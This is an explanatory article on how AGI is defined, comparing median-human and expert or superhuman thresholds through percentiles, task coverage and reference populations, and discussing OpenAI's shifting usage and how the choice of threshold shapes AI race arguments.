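# Defining AGI as average-human or superhuman performance, and what the choice does to AI races

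## What AGI means and why the required level is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is capable across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People who use the term mostly agree on this but disagree about how capable the system must be. Some require it to do about as well as an ordinary person, while others require it to outperform experts, or everyone alive. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build AGI, and a commission that reports to the US Congress has urged the country to race for it. It is often unclear which level of capability they mean.

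AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, software that does well in one specialised area. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel gave chess-playing, medical diagnosis and mathematical theorem-proving as examples. They wanted a program that could solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains". That phrase doesn't specify how well the program must solve them.

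### Generality and performance

A definition of AGI therefore has to specify how many kinds of task the system must handle and how well it must handle them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) calls the first generality and the second performance. A system can have much of one and little of the other. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives the examples of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots), which were general but barely articulate.

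Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, arranged the two dimensions in a grid. The rows rank performance from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "Superhuman" (better than all humans). The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. In the narrow column, Apple's Siri and IBM's Watson are "Competent", and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is two levels higher. In the general column, the researchers rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals "Emerging" and marked "Competent AGI" as not yet achieved.

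Morris and colleagues' grid divides performance more finely than generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it treated generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposed five degrees of generality.

People who disagree about whether a system is "really general" may be disagreeing about how well it must perform. Morris and colleagues measure generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so raising the level shrinks the range. They judged that the chatbots of September 2023 matched the median skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other tasks, including mathematics. Those chatbots were general by the standard of an unskilled person, but met the standard of a competent one on only some tasks.

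### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on military risk, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the balance between armed powers. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. His definition did not depend on whether the systems were conscious.

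The ambiguity behind the present dispute is as old as the term AGI, which Gubrud defined with the words "rival or surpass." Read strictly, that wording includes a system that only rivals the brain. Gubrud also offered one way to resolve the ambiguity, since he thought the difference would hardly matter in practice: "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." He reasoned that a machine with human intelligence would not tire and would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and that its owners could copy it without a twenty-year education for each copy.

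Gubrud's usage did not catch on, and the name came into circulation separately. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but found nothing better. The existing label "strong AI" had drawbacks because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his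 suggestion to 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's work. It dates the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers 2005.

The term AGI emphasized breadth. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. They were reacting against projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard the term as a pejorative for everyone else's research.

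The required level was still unsettled. Legg and Goertzel described AGI to other computer scientists as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. But Goertzel (2007) disliked the phrase "human level AI" because "it sets the goal too low", and because he could not see what "human level" would mean for a radically non-human mind. He has largely held to this view, telling Musser in 2026 that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Some psychologists also doubt that intelligence can be general. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", since different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against one another. Pennachin and Goertzel had conceded part of this from the start, writing that human intelligence is "not all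 that general" and that much of it serves vision, movement and social life.

### Percentiles and the "average human"

A definition of AGI based on human performance has to specify which people the system is compared with and how well it must do relative to them. That level is usually given as a percentile, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the group. The median is the 50th percentile, the score of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by score. The mean is the sum of all the scores divided by the number of people.

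The median and the mean can differ widely. Suppose five people attempt a set of mathematics problems and solve 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 of them. The median is 4 and the mean is 10. A program that solves 6 beats four of the five people but still scores below the mean, because the person who solved 36 raises it.

In the debate over AGI, "average human" nearly always means the median person. Morris and colleagues set their "Competent" level at the 50th percentile, and Burnell and colleagues use the median of a human sample as one reference point. The practical reason is that a percentile requires only a ranking, so it allows comparison across tasks that share no unit, such as proving a theorem and calming an angry customer. Taking a mean across such tasks would require someone to decide how much each is worth relative to the others.

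A percentile is meaningful only if we know the reference population, the people with whom the system is compared. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For translation from Japanese, the 50th percentile would be the level of a working translator under the first definition, but in most countries it would mean no ability to translate Japanese under the second.

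An "average human" standard is also stricter than it sounds when it applies to every faculty at once. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and describe a system that scores above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. But far fewer than half of the people in the sample would pass that test. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who score well on one faculty tend to score well on others, which raises the share. It would be one in eleven if scores were bell-shaped with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

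Percentiles are a poor guide at the top of the scale. In a country of 100 million adults, a million people are above the 99th percentile, and the best of them are far above it. Burnell and colleagues still use the 99th percentile for their highest profile because the uncertainty around a sample's single best score is hard to quantify. They warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. It is easier to check whether a system outperforms almost everyone tested than whether it outperforms all humans.

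### Superintelligence and races

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is a level above all of these. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill in dealing with other people among those fields, as well as creative work in science. The paper makes a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. The early AGI researchers fully expected AGI to lead to ASI. A common reason for expecting this is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. These researchers still distinguished between the two terms, but many people no longer do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI.

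Race dynamics are the ways competition to be first changes rivals' speed and caution. Gubrud borrowed his account from Cold War strategy. In his terms, an arms race is unstable if surging ahead of a competitor can bring a significant advantage. It is stable if rivals will match any extra effort and the balance of power does not depend much on who is slightly ahead. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Gubrud doubted that any country would gain one through nanotechnology, but he thought the fear of it was still the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. He believed most of his reasoning also applied to advanced AI. If he was right, rivals' beliefs about what AGI would give its owner can drive a race whether or not they are true. Those beliefs also affect caution, because a developer that pauses for a month of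 safety tests risks losing far more if the winner takes everything than if second place is nearly as good as first.

### Two thresholds in one sentence

A low threshold makes AGI look near. Legg, for example, separates "minimal AGI", which could do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories. He gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. AGI looks decisive if the threshold is high, because a state has clear reason to fear a rival whose machines out-think its best scientists and generals. Its reason to fear a rival with a machine as clever as the median adult is much less obvious. Someone who combines the early date for the low threshold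 with the stakes of the high one can argue for great haste, but may be describing a system that nobody expects by that date.

The clearest case comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Its top recommendation in 2024 was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commission member Michael Kuiken argued in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The commission's definition, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024), covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" which "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition but replaces "usurp" with "surpass". A machine that equalled an ordinary person in every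 domain would arguably meet the first half of the definition but would certainly fail the second.

Read charitably, the word "would" may signal a forecast that any system that matches people will soon surpass the best of them. That may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, and including it in a definition means assuming it without any. Other writers avoid this problem by naming a level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its short overview *AGI* that the common definition is "match or exceed" human capabilities, then says it will use the term to mean the automation of most non-physical work at an expert level.

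The choice of threshold matters more the longer AI takes to pass from the level of the median person to that of the best. If this takes a few months, the two halves of the commission's sentence describe nearly the same event. If it takes a decade, a government could win a race to the first level without gaining what it wanted from the race. The gap would matter less if Gubrud was right that a human-level machine would have more than human effects because it could be copied and run fast. It would also matter less if companies and states would compete just as hard whichever system they expected. Judging any of this requires knowing the level each definition sets, the share of tasks on which a system must reach it, and the people who set the standard.

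## Definitions that ask for average human performance

Definitions of AGI that compare systems with people can all take the same form. A system counts as AGI if it performs at or above percentile *q* of a population *P* on at least a share *k* of the tasks in a set *T*. The share *k* is the definition's coverage, and *P* is its reference population. An average-human threshold sets *q* at or near 50.

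To apply such a definition, an evaluator ranks the members of *P* by their scores on each task, checks whether the system does at least as well as the person at percentile *q*, and counts the tasks on which it does. If *T* contains 200 tasks and the system reaches the median on 170 of them, its coverage is 85%, which is enough if *k* is 80% but not if *k* is 90%. Strength on one task can't make up for weakness on another, because a program that beats every human at chess gets credit for one task, the same as a program that plays like the median player.

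### Five definitions in one form

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The quotation became widely known through New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), but reports disagree about its origin. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* credits The New Yorker instead, and says he had already used it on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. The original appears to be an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, which the venture capital firm Greylock dates to its August 2022 summit. Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of the recording, has the definition in almost the same words.

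According to IBTimes UK, Altman's fuller version covers any computer work that people would be content to leave to a remote colleague, including training as a doctor or a skilled programmer. Altman has since grown less attached to the term. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that in January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said some people would apply it to each of the five levels OpenAI uses to track its progress.

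Two Google DeepMind papers that Shane Legg co-wrote also use the median. Morris and colleagues define "Competent AGI" as a system that performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop after AGI, uses "AGI" to mean a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Legg's "minimal AGI" is also based on the typical person. His "full AGI" would have to match exceptional achievements too, such as composing symphonies, so it belongs with the higher thresholds.

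*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult, rather than an average one, in both the breadth of its mental abilities ("versatility") and its skill in each of them ("proficiency").

| Definition | Coverage (*k*) | Tasks (*T*) | Percentile (*q*) | Reference population (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's median co-worker | All or nearly all | Remote work on a computer, including learning a profession | 50 | Unclear: people in general, or people one would hire |
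| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | "Most" | Cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | At least 50 | Adults who have the relevant skill |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | "Most" | Cognitive tasks | About 50 | Today's humans |
| Legg's minimal AGI | All, with no weak point found | Cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | About 50 | People in general |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All (a score of 100%) | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | No percentile given | Well-educated adults |

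Some of these entries are interpretations, because the definitions omit details. Neither DeepMind paper gives a number for "most", which could mean 51% or 95%. Altman's "median human" gives a percentile but doesn't specify the population.

### The five levels

Morris and colleagues place the median on a longer scale, which starts at level 0, "No AI", for software such as calculators and compilers. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column shows the situation in September 2023.

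| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), Dall-E 2 (images) | Not yet achieved |
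| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Not yet achieved; the authors call this artificial superintelligence |

A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so a "Competent" system may be "Expert" or even "Superhuman" on some of them. The step from level 1 ("Emerging") to level 2 ("Competent") is larger than it looks because the comparison group changes along with the percentile, from people who lack the skill to people who have it.

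Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is probably the best match for many earlier definitions, including Legg's, and suggest that reaching it may bring rapid social change. They exclude physical tasks from *T*, but require a system to be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a person for help. A system gets credit for a task it could do, even if nobody has put it to work. For example, a program able to practise medicine would get credit for that even in a country that bans programs from doing so.

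### How much a system has to cover

Whether ordinary people would themselves meet a definition depends on the value of *k*. If ten tasks are unrelated, hardly anyone would beat the median on all of them, as the earlier calculation for ten faculties showed, but about 38% of people would beat it on at least six and about 5% on at least eight. The gaps are narrower for real abilities, but beating the median on most tasks is still much easier than beating it on all of them.

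Legg's proposed test for AGI is stricter than requiring a high value of *k*. As The Decoder describes it, a system first has to pass all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months searching for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies only if they find none. These teams look for the tasks the system does worst, whereas an ordinary test takes a sample. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks would do very well on a sample, but a team that tried 1,000 tasks at random would expect ten failures, and a team that chose them cleverly would find more. Few people would pass this test, since almost everyone does some everyday task worse than most people.

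Hendrycks and colleagues build their coverage requirement from psychology. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that rests on more than a century of test results. Psychologists produced it with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. From this map Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities:

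- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed on simple tasks

Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score and divides into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, gives 2% each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The questions range from what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete to the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. The framework describes the kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand or with the best tests available at the time.

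Weighting the abilities equally favors breadth, and because the score for each ability is capped, strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. A system that could not store new long-term memories would score at most 90%, however good it was at mathematics. GPT-5, the stronger of the two models in the paper, scored 57%.

A score of 100% may be more than the typical well-educated adult could manage. The sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a way of posing the human figure, in ancient sculpture. The general knowledge category includes facts that are familiar to most educated people, but also facts important enough that most have been exposed to them, and people forget much of what they are exposed to. However, Hendrycks and colleagues call their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", because they test basic abilities and leave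 out specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100% without being able to do a lawyer's job.

### Which people

For specialised work, the reference population matters far more than the percentile, because the median adult cannot practise law or write software, while the median lawyer or programmer can. Suppose one adult in 200 can practise law, and everyone else would do it worse. The median lawyer then does better than the 99.5% of adults who are not lawyers and half of the remaining 0.5%, which is the 99.75th percentile of all adults. More generally, if a share *f* of the population has a skill, someone at percentile *q* among the skilled is at percentile 100 − *f* × (100 − *q*) in the whole population.

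If a definition compares a system with all adults, professional skills add almost no difficulty to the test. Most adults have never written a computer program, so a system that can write a short working program is already above the median. Nearly all the difficulty comes from things that most people do, such as following a conversation or planning a trip.

Every profession counts if the comparison is with skilled adults. If *T* includes the work of hundreds of occupations, "Competent AGI" has to equal the median lawyer, programmer, accountant and translator at once, which no single person could do. Calling this an average-human threshold is therefore misleading overall, even though the comparison on each task is with an average practitioner.

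Altman's definition could mean the median person or the median co-worker. Miessler, in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, notes that the median IQ is 100 and that a solid programmer, attorney or scientist needs more. Miessler suggests about 120 for a competent colleague in demanding knowledge work. If Miessler is right, a co-worker of median ability in such an office would score around the 91st percentile of all people on an IQ test with the usual standard deviation of 15 points.

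*From AGI to ASI* has the same ambiguity. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues, which implies a comparison with skilled adults, but later they put it at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans. The two standards are nearly the same for conversation but far apart for surgery planning or tax law. The ambiguity matters little in a paper about what follows AGI, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the definition to decide whether AGI had arrived.

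One solution is to compare how well people and systems learn. Altman's co-worker can learn to be a doctor, which doesn't require knowing medicine on the first day. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, similarly describes an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The median adult's ignorance of law then doesn't matter, because the comparison is with what that adult could do after studying it. However, the definition has to specify how much teaching the person and the system each get, since a month of training and seven years of it set very different standards. The median adult also probably wouldn't become a good doctor even after years of medical school, so Altman's example may again describe someone above the median.

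### Why set the threshold so low?

Ordinary people are the clearest examples of general intelligence we have. They hold conversations, find their way around new places and learn unfamiliar jobs. A definition that most of them fail may describe something important, but "human-level intelligence" is an odd name for it. Legg made this point in a 2023 post, quoted by Marcus, that defined AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. He added that critics who now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it" were showing how much progress AI had made.

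If a system must do anything that some human can do, the standard rises well above average, perhaps unnoticed, because it includes the best work of every living mathematician and novelist. A lower threshold also has a practical use. If people reserve the name AGI for systems that outdo everyone, they have no name for the stage just before, when there may still be time to prepare.

This argument supports only some of the definitions in the table. It supports comparing AI with people in general rather than with skilled adults, because no individual could meet "Competent AGI" across hundreds of occupations. It also supports a moderate *k*, because very few people are above average at everything, and it is hard to reconcile with Legg's own months-long search for weaknesses. A critic could accept the argument and still reply that the word matters less than the consequences. Much of what people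 hope for or fear from AGI, such as a rapid increase in scientific discoveries, would come from work that the median person doesn't do.

### Is there a fixed human level?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreement on which tasks to use, how to combine scores, or how much time and equipment to allow. A lawyer with a week and a legal database sets a much higher standard than the same lawyer with ten minutes and no notes. Majumdar adds that even an agreed human baseline would not measure generality, since human abilities suit a narrow range of environments. For example, people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. Majumdar concludes that human-level intelligence is "a sociological comparison" and cannot be the basis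 of a theoretical definition.

Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. In the general form, suppose *k* is 95% and a system reaches the threshold on 95.5% of tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. If one percentage point of weight moves from tasks on which the system succeeds to tasks on which it fails, its coverage drops to 94.5% and it no longer qualifies. When coverage is a simple share like this, the problem is serious only for systems just above 95%. A system at 99% would still qualify, because moving one percentage point of weight changes coverage by at most one percentage point.

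These are good reasons to reject a bare claim that a system is "human-level", but they don't rule out more precise claims. Majumdar holds that statements about AGI become meaningful once someone specifies the tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance and the resources allowed. That amounts to filling in *k*, *T*, *q* and *P* and adding the weight of each task and the budget. The resulting standard is a choice, like the passing mark in a driving test, but people can still apply it consistently.

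Genewein and colleagues accept that the human standard moves, because better education and technology make people more capable. They note that in the extreme case, people could perform any task at the level of a superintelligence by building one and asking it. They avoid this by fixing AGI at the level of people today. They also see little need for a sharp line, since they think of intelligence as a continuum. They cite the Legg-Hutter score as theoretical support. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score helps to explain what "more intelligent" could mean, but nobody can compute it exactly, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether a particular system has reached the median.

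Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute also objected to the language, calling the comparison of AI with median or average humans "a bit offensive", according to IBTimes UK. His objection is a reason to choose the words more carefully, but it doesn't help decide where the threshold should be.

### Did Legg lower the goal?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, responded to Legg's 2023 post by accusing him of moving the goalposts. He compared the new definition to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. In 2022, Marcus had defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond)" those of people, and he recalled that Legg had not objected. That same year, he offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with five tests. Ordinary people could pass three of them: understanding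 a film, understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most people could not pass the other two: writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Marcus says the field generally found these tests reasonable at the time.

Marcus mainly argues that an AGI should be reliable. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but they expect a calculator to be right every time, not just more often than the average person. Marcus thinks an AGI should likewise do what people ask, and correctly identify and decline the tasks it cannot do. He also doubted that high test scores showed much, since a model may have memorised the answers from its training data, while the people it is compared with have had no preparation.

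The history only partly supports the charge. When Legg and Goertzel were popularising the term AGI, Legg already described it in terms of the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. That description limited the range of tasks but did not specify how well a system had to do them. The 2023 version added typical performance as the standard. Marcus's own wording is similarly unclear about the level required, because a system "comparable to" human intelligence might be comparable to the median person.

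The point about reliability is harder to dismiss, though it is partly about whether a machine is good enough to rely on, which is a separate question from whether it has human-level intelligence. Most people would fail Marcus's calculator standard. An AGI would also probably be better at arithmetic than the median person, since the threshold is a minimum, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks because current models already are. But a definition based only on typical scores can miss rare, serious mistakes. A system that drafts contracts better than the median lawyer on most days but invents a clause once a month might pass the test and still be unfit for the job. Including the frequency and severity of errors in each task's score would fix this in any definition of this form, without raising *q*.

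Marcus later co-wrote a paper with Hendrycks and colleagues whose definition of AGI goes partway in this direction. Its test includes arithmetic and recalling facts without making them up. Its standard is a well-educated adult, which is higher than Legg's typical person but lower than the standard in Marcus's bet with Musk, since few well-educated adults could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

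## Definitions that ask for expert or superhuman performance

OpenAI's Charter, which the company published in April 2018, uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans, so the standard could lie anywhere between the median adult and the best practitioner of every trade. The definition sounds harder to satisfy than the average-human ones because a system has to beat people rather than match them, but how much harder depends on which people are meant.

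### Which humans does the Charter mean?

In the last section's terms, OpenAI specified the tasks *T* (economically valuable work) and a rough coverage *k* ("most"), but not the percentile *q* or the reference population *P*. If "humans" means adults in general, the standard is very low for specialised work such as patent law. A system would have to outperform even the top engineers and salespeople, across most of the economy, if "humans" means the best person in each line of work.

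The most natural reading lies between these. Whoever pays for economically valuable work will compare the system with the people who now do it. On this reading, *P* is the people who work in each occupation and *q* is just above 50, which puts the Charter's AGI close to the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues.

The Charter is stricter in one respect, because it does not exempt physical tasks. If 45% of paid work required a body, a system that exists only as software would have to outperform people at more than 90% of the remaining work (50 of the other 55 percentage points) to reach a majority. The word "autonomous" also excludes a system that drafts superb contracts but needs a lawyer to direct each step.

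Economic value is an awkward measure because AI changes it. If AI took over work worth 40% of the economy, competition cut the price of that work by nine-tenths, and people bought no more of it than before, its value would fall from 40 units out of 100 to 4 out of 64, or about 6% of the total. Measured by value, the system would then outperform people at a much smaller share of work, although it had lost no ability. To apply the definition, people have to value each kind of work as of a fixed date, which OpenAI did not specify.

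The expert-level definition METR uses states the required level of performance more clearly, and it covers complex projects that last for months. Surveys of forecasters have used standards such as the 90th percentile of professionals, or "high-level machine intelligence" that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### From Nobel laureates to whole research fields

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) instead uses "powerful AI" for a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and work alone on a task for days or weeks, using a computer as a remote employee would.

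No Nobel laureate comes close to meeting Amodei's standard. A prize-winning biologist is exceptional at biology but may be an ordinary programmer, so the standard is really an exceptional specialist in each field. It is also hard to test, because Nobel committees reward discoveries, which depend partly on luck and persistence. Amodei's description also includes millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This makes it hard to tell how much of the change he predicts would come from each copy's ability and how much from the number of copies.

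With a superhuman threshold, such as the top level in Morris and colleagues' grid, no one has to choose a reference population, because a system that beats everyone also beats the median member of any group. But someone has to find out how good the best person is, which is easy in chess and close to impossible in parenting or diplomacy.

Some definitions compare AI with people who are themselves using AI. An article on europe.pub quotes OpenAI on AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". This standard rises whenever the assistants improve. It works only if the people have to use a weaker system than the one being tested, because otherwise they could give that system the task and match its performance.

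Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 description of superintelligence by fixing the level of technology. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the tools and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks of human interest, in a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 30,000 experts, the superintelligence would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of work within a year.

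Genewein and colleagues compare an AI system with whatever does best at a task, whether a group of thousands, a smaller team or one person, because having thousands of people helps a great deal in designing a jet engine but little in playing chess. Nobody could run the full comparison. The nearest real evidence is what large research fields achieved between 2010 and 2020, although their tools improved during that time.

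Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as the point where adding a large group of humans to a system no longer improves its results. They set this definition aside because that point might be much harder to reach, and because the definition could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans would be obsolete. They note that humans would still have to decide which results were worth having. They also say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

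| Definition | Coverage (*k*) | Tasks (*T*) | Level required (*q*) | Compared with (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Most" | Economically valuable work, with no exemption for physical work | Better than "humans" | Not specified; most naturally, the people who do each job |
| METR's working definition | "Vast majority" | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Expert | Not specified; presumably skilled workers |
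| Amodei's "powerful AI" | "Most relevant fields" | Intellectual work that a person can do through a computer | Above a Nobel laureate | Specialists in each field |
| "Superhuman" (Morris and colleagues) | "Most" | Cognitive tasks | Above everyone | All individual humans |
| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | "Virtually all" | Tasks and domains of human interest | Above the best collective result | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years |

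### How OpenAI's usage has moved

OpenAI and its leaders have used "AGI" for several levels of performance. Altman's August 2022 definition, a median human co-worker, sets an average-human threshold, at least on its face. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That description doesn't mention work and seems to require more than median performance.

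Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever distinguished superintelligence from AGI, using "superintelligence" for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

Once the higher level had its own name, AGI could refer to something more modest. In July 2024 OpenAI shared a five-level scale that runs from chatbots to AI able to do the work of an organisation. Enlightened Spectator points out in *Artificial General Intelligence* that none of the levels is labelled AGI. That December, Heath reported in The Verge that Altman had predicted AGI would come sooner than most people think and would "matter much less". Altman said that a long stretch of progress would follow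 before superintelligence, and that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". In February 2023 OpenAI had said it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, but by the end of 2024 Altman was linking much of the danger to superintelligence.

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying the term was not useful, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reports that he later suggested AGI might already have gone by.

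The company's 2026 statements are looser still. Altman's *Our principles* (26 April 2026) restated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but did not define AGI, and it also used the terms "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift of attention from a future AGI to the present. Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (8 June 2026) promised "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth, which makes AGI sound like a product that people would use much as they use electricity.

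When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents the announcement alongside the Charter's definition, but Brockman did not apply a fixed standard to the model. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* (Information Age) reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

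Most recently, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Superintelligence here covers a range of levels above a human baseline that can rise, whereas Genewein and colleagues use a fixed baseline.

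None of these statements includes a percentile or, apart from Altman's "median human", a description of the people the system must match or beat. It is therefore impossible to show that OpenAI's standard fell, or that Astra met it. The record is consistent with OpenAI lowering its standard so that it could announce success, but also with the simpler explanation that one word became too coarse as systems improved and the company needed a second.

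### Reasons for a high threshold

The economic argument for a high threshold is that employers replace specialists rather than average people. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays will compare it with radiologists. Hiring also selects for ability. If a firm ranks 20 applicants correctly and hires the best, that person will be at about the 95th percentile, on average, of those who might have applied. A system at the median of the profession would do worse work than this recruit.

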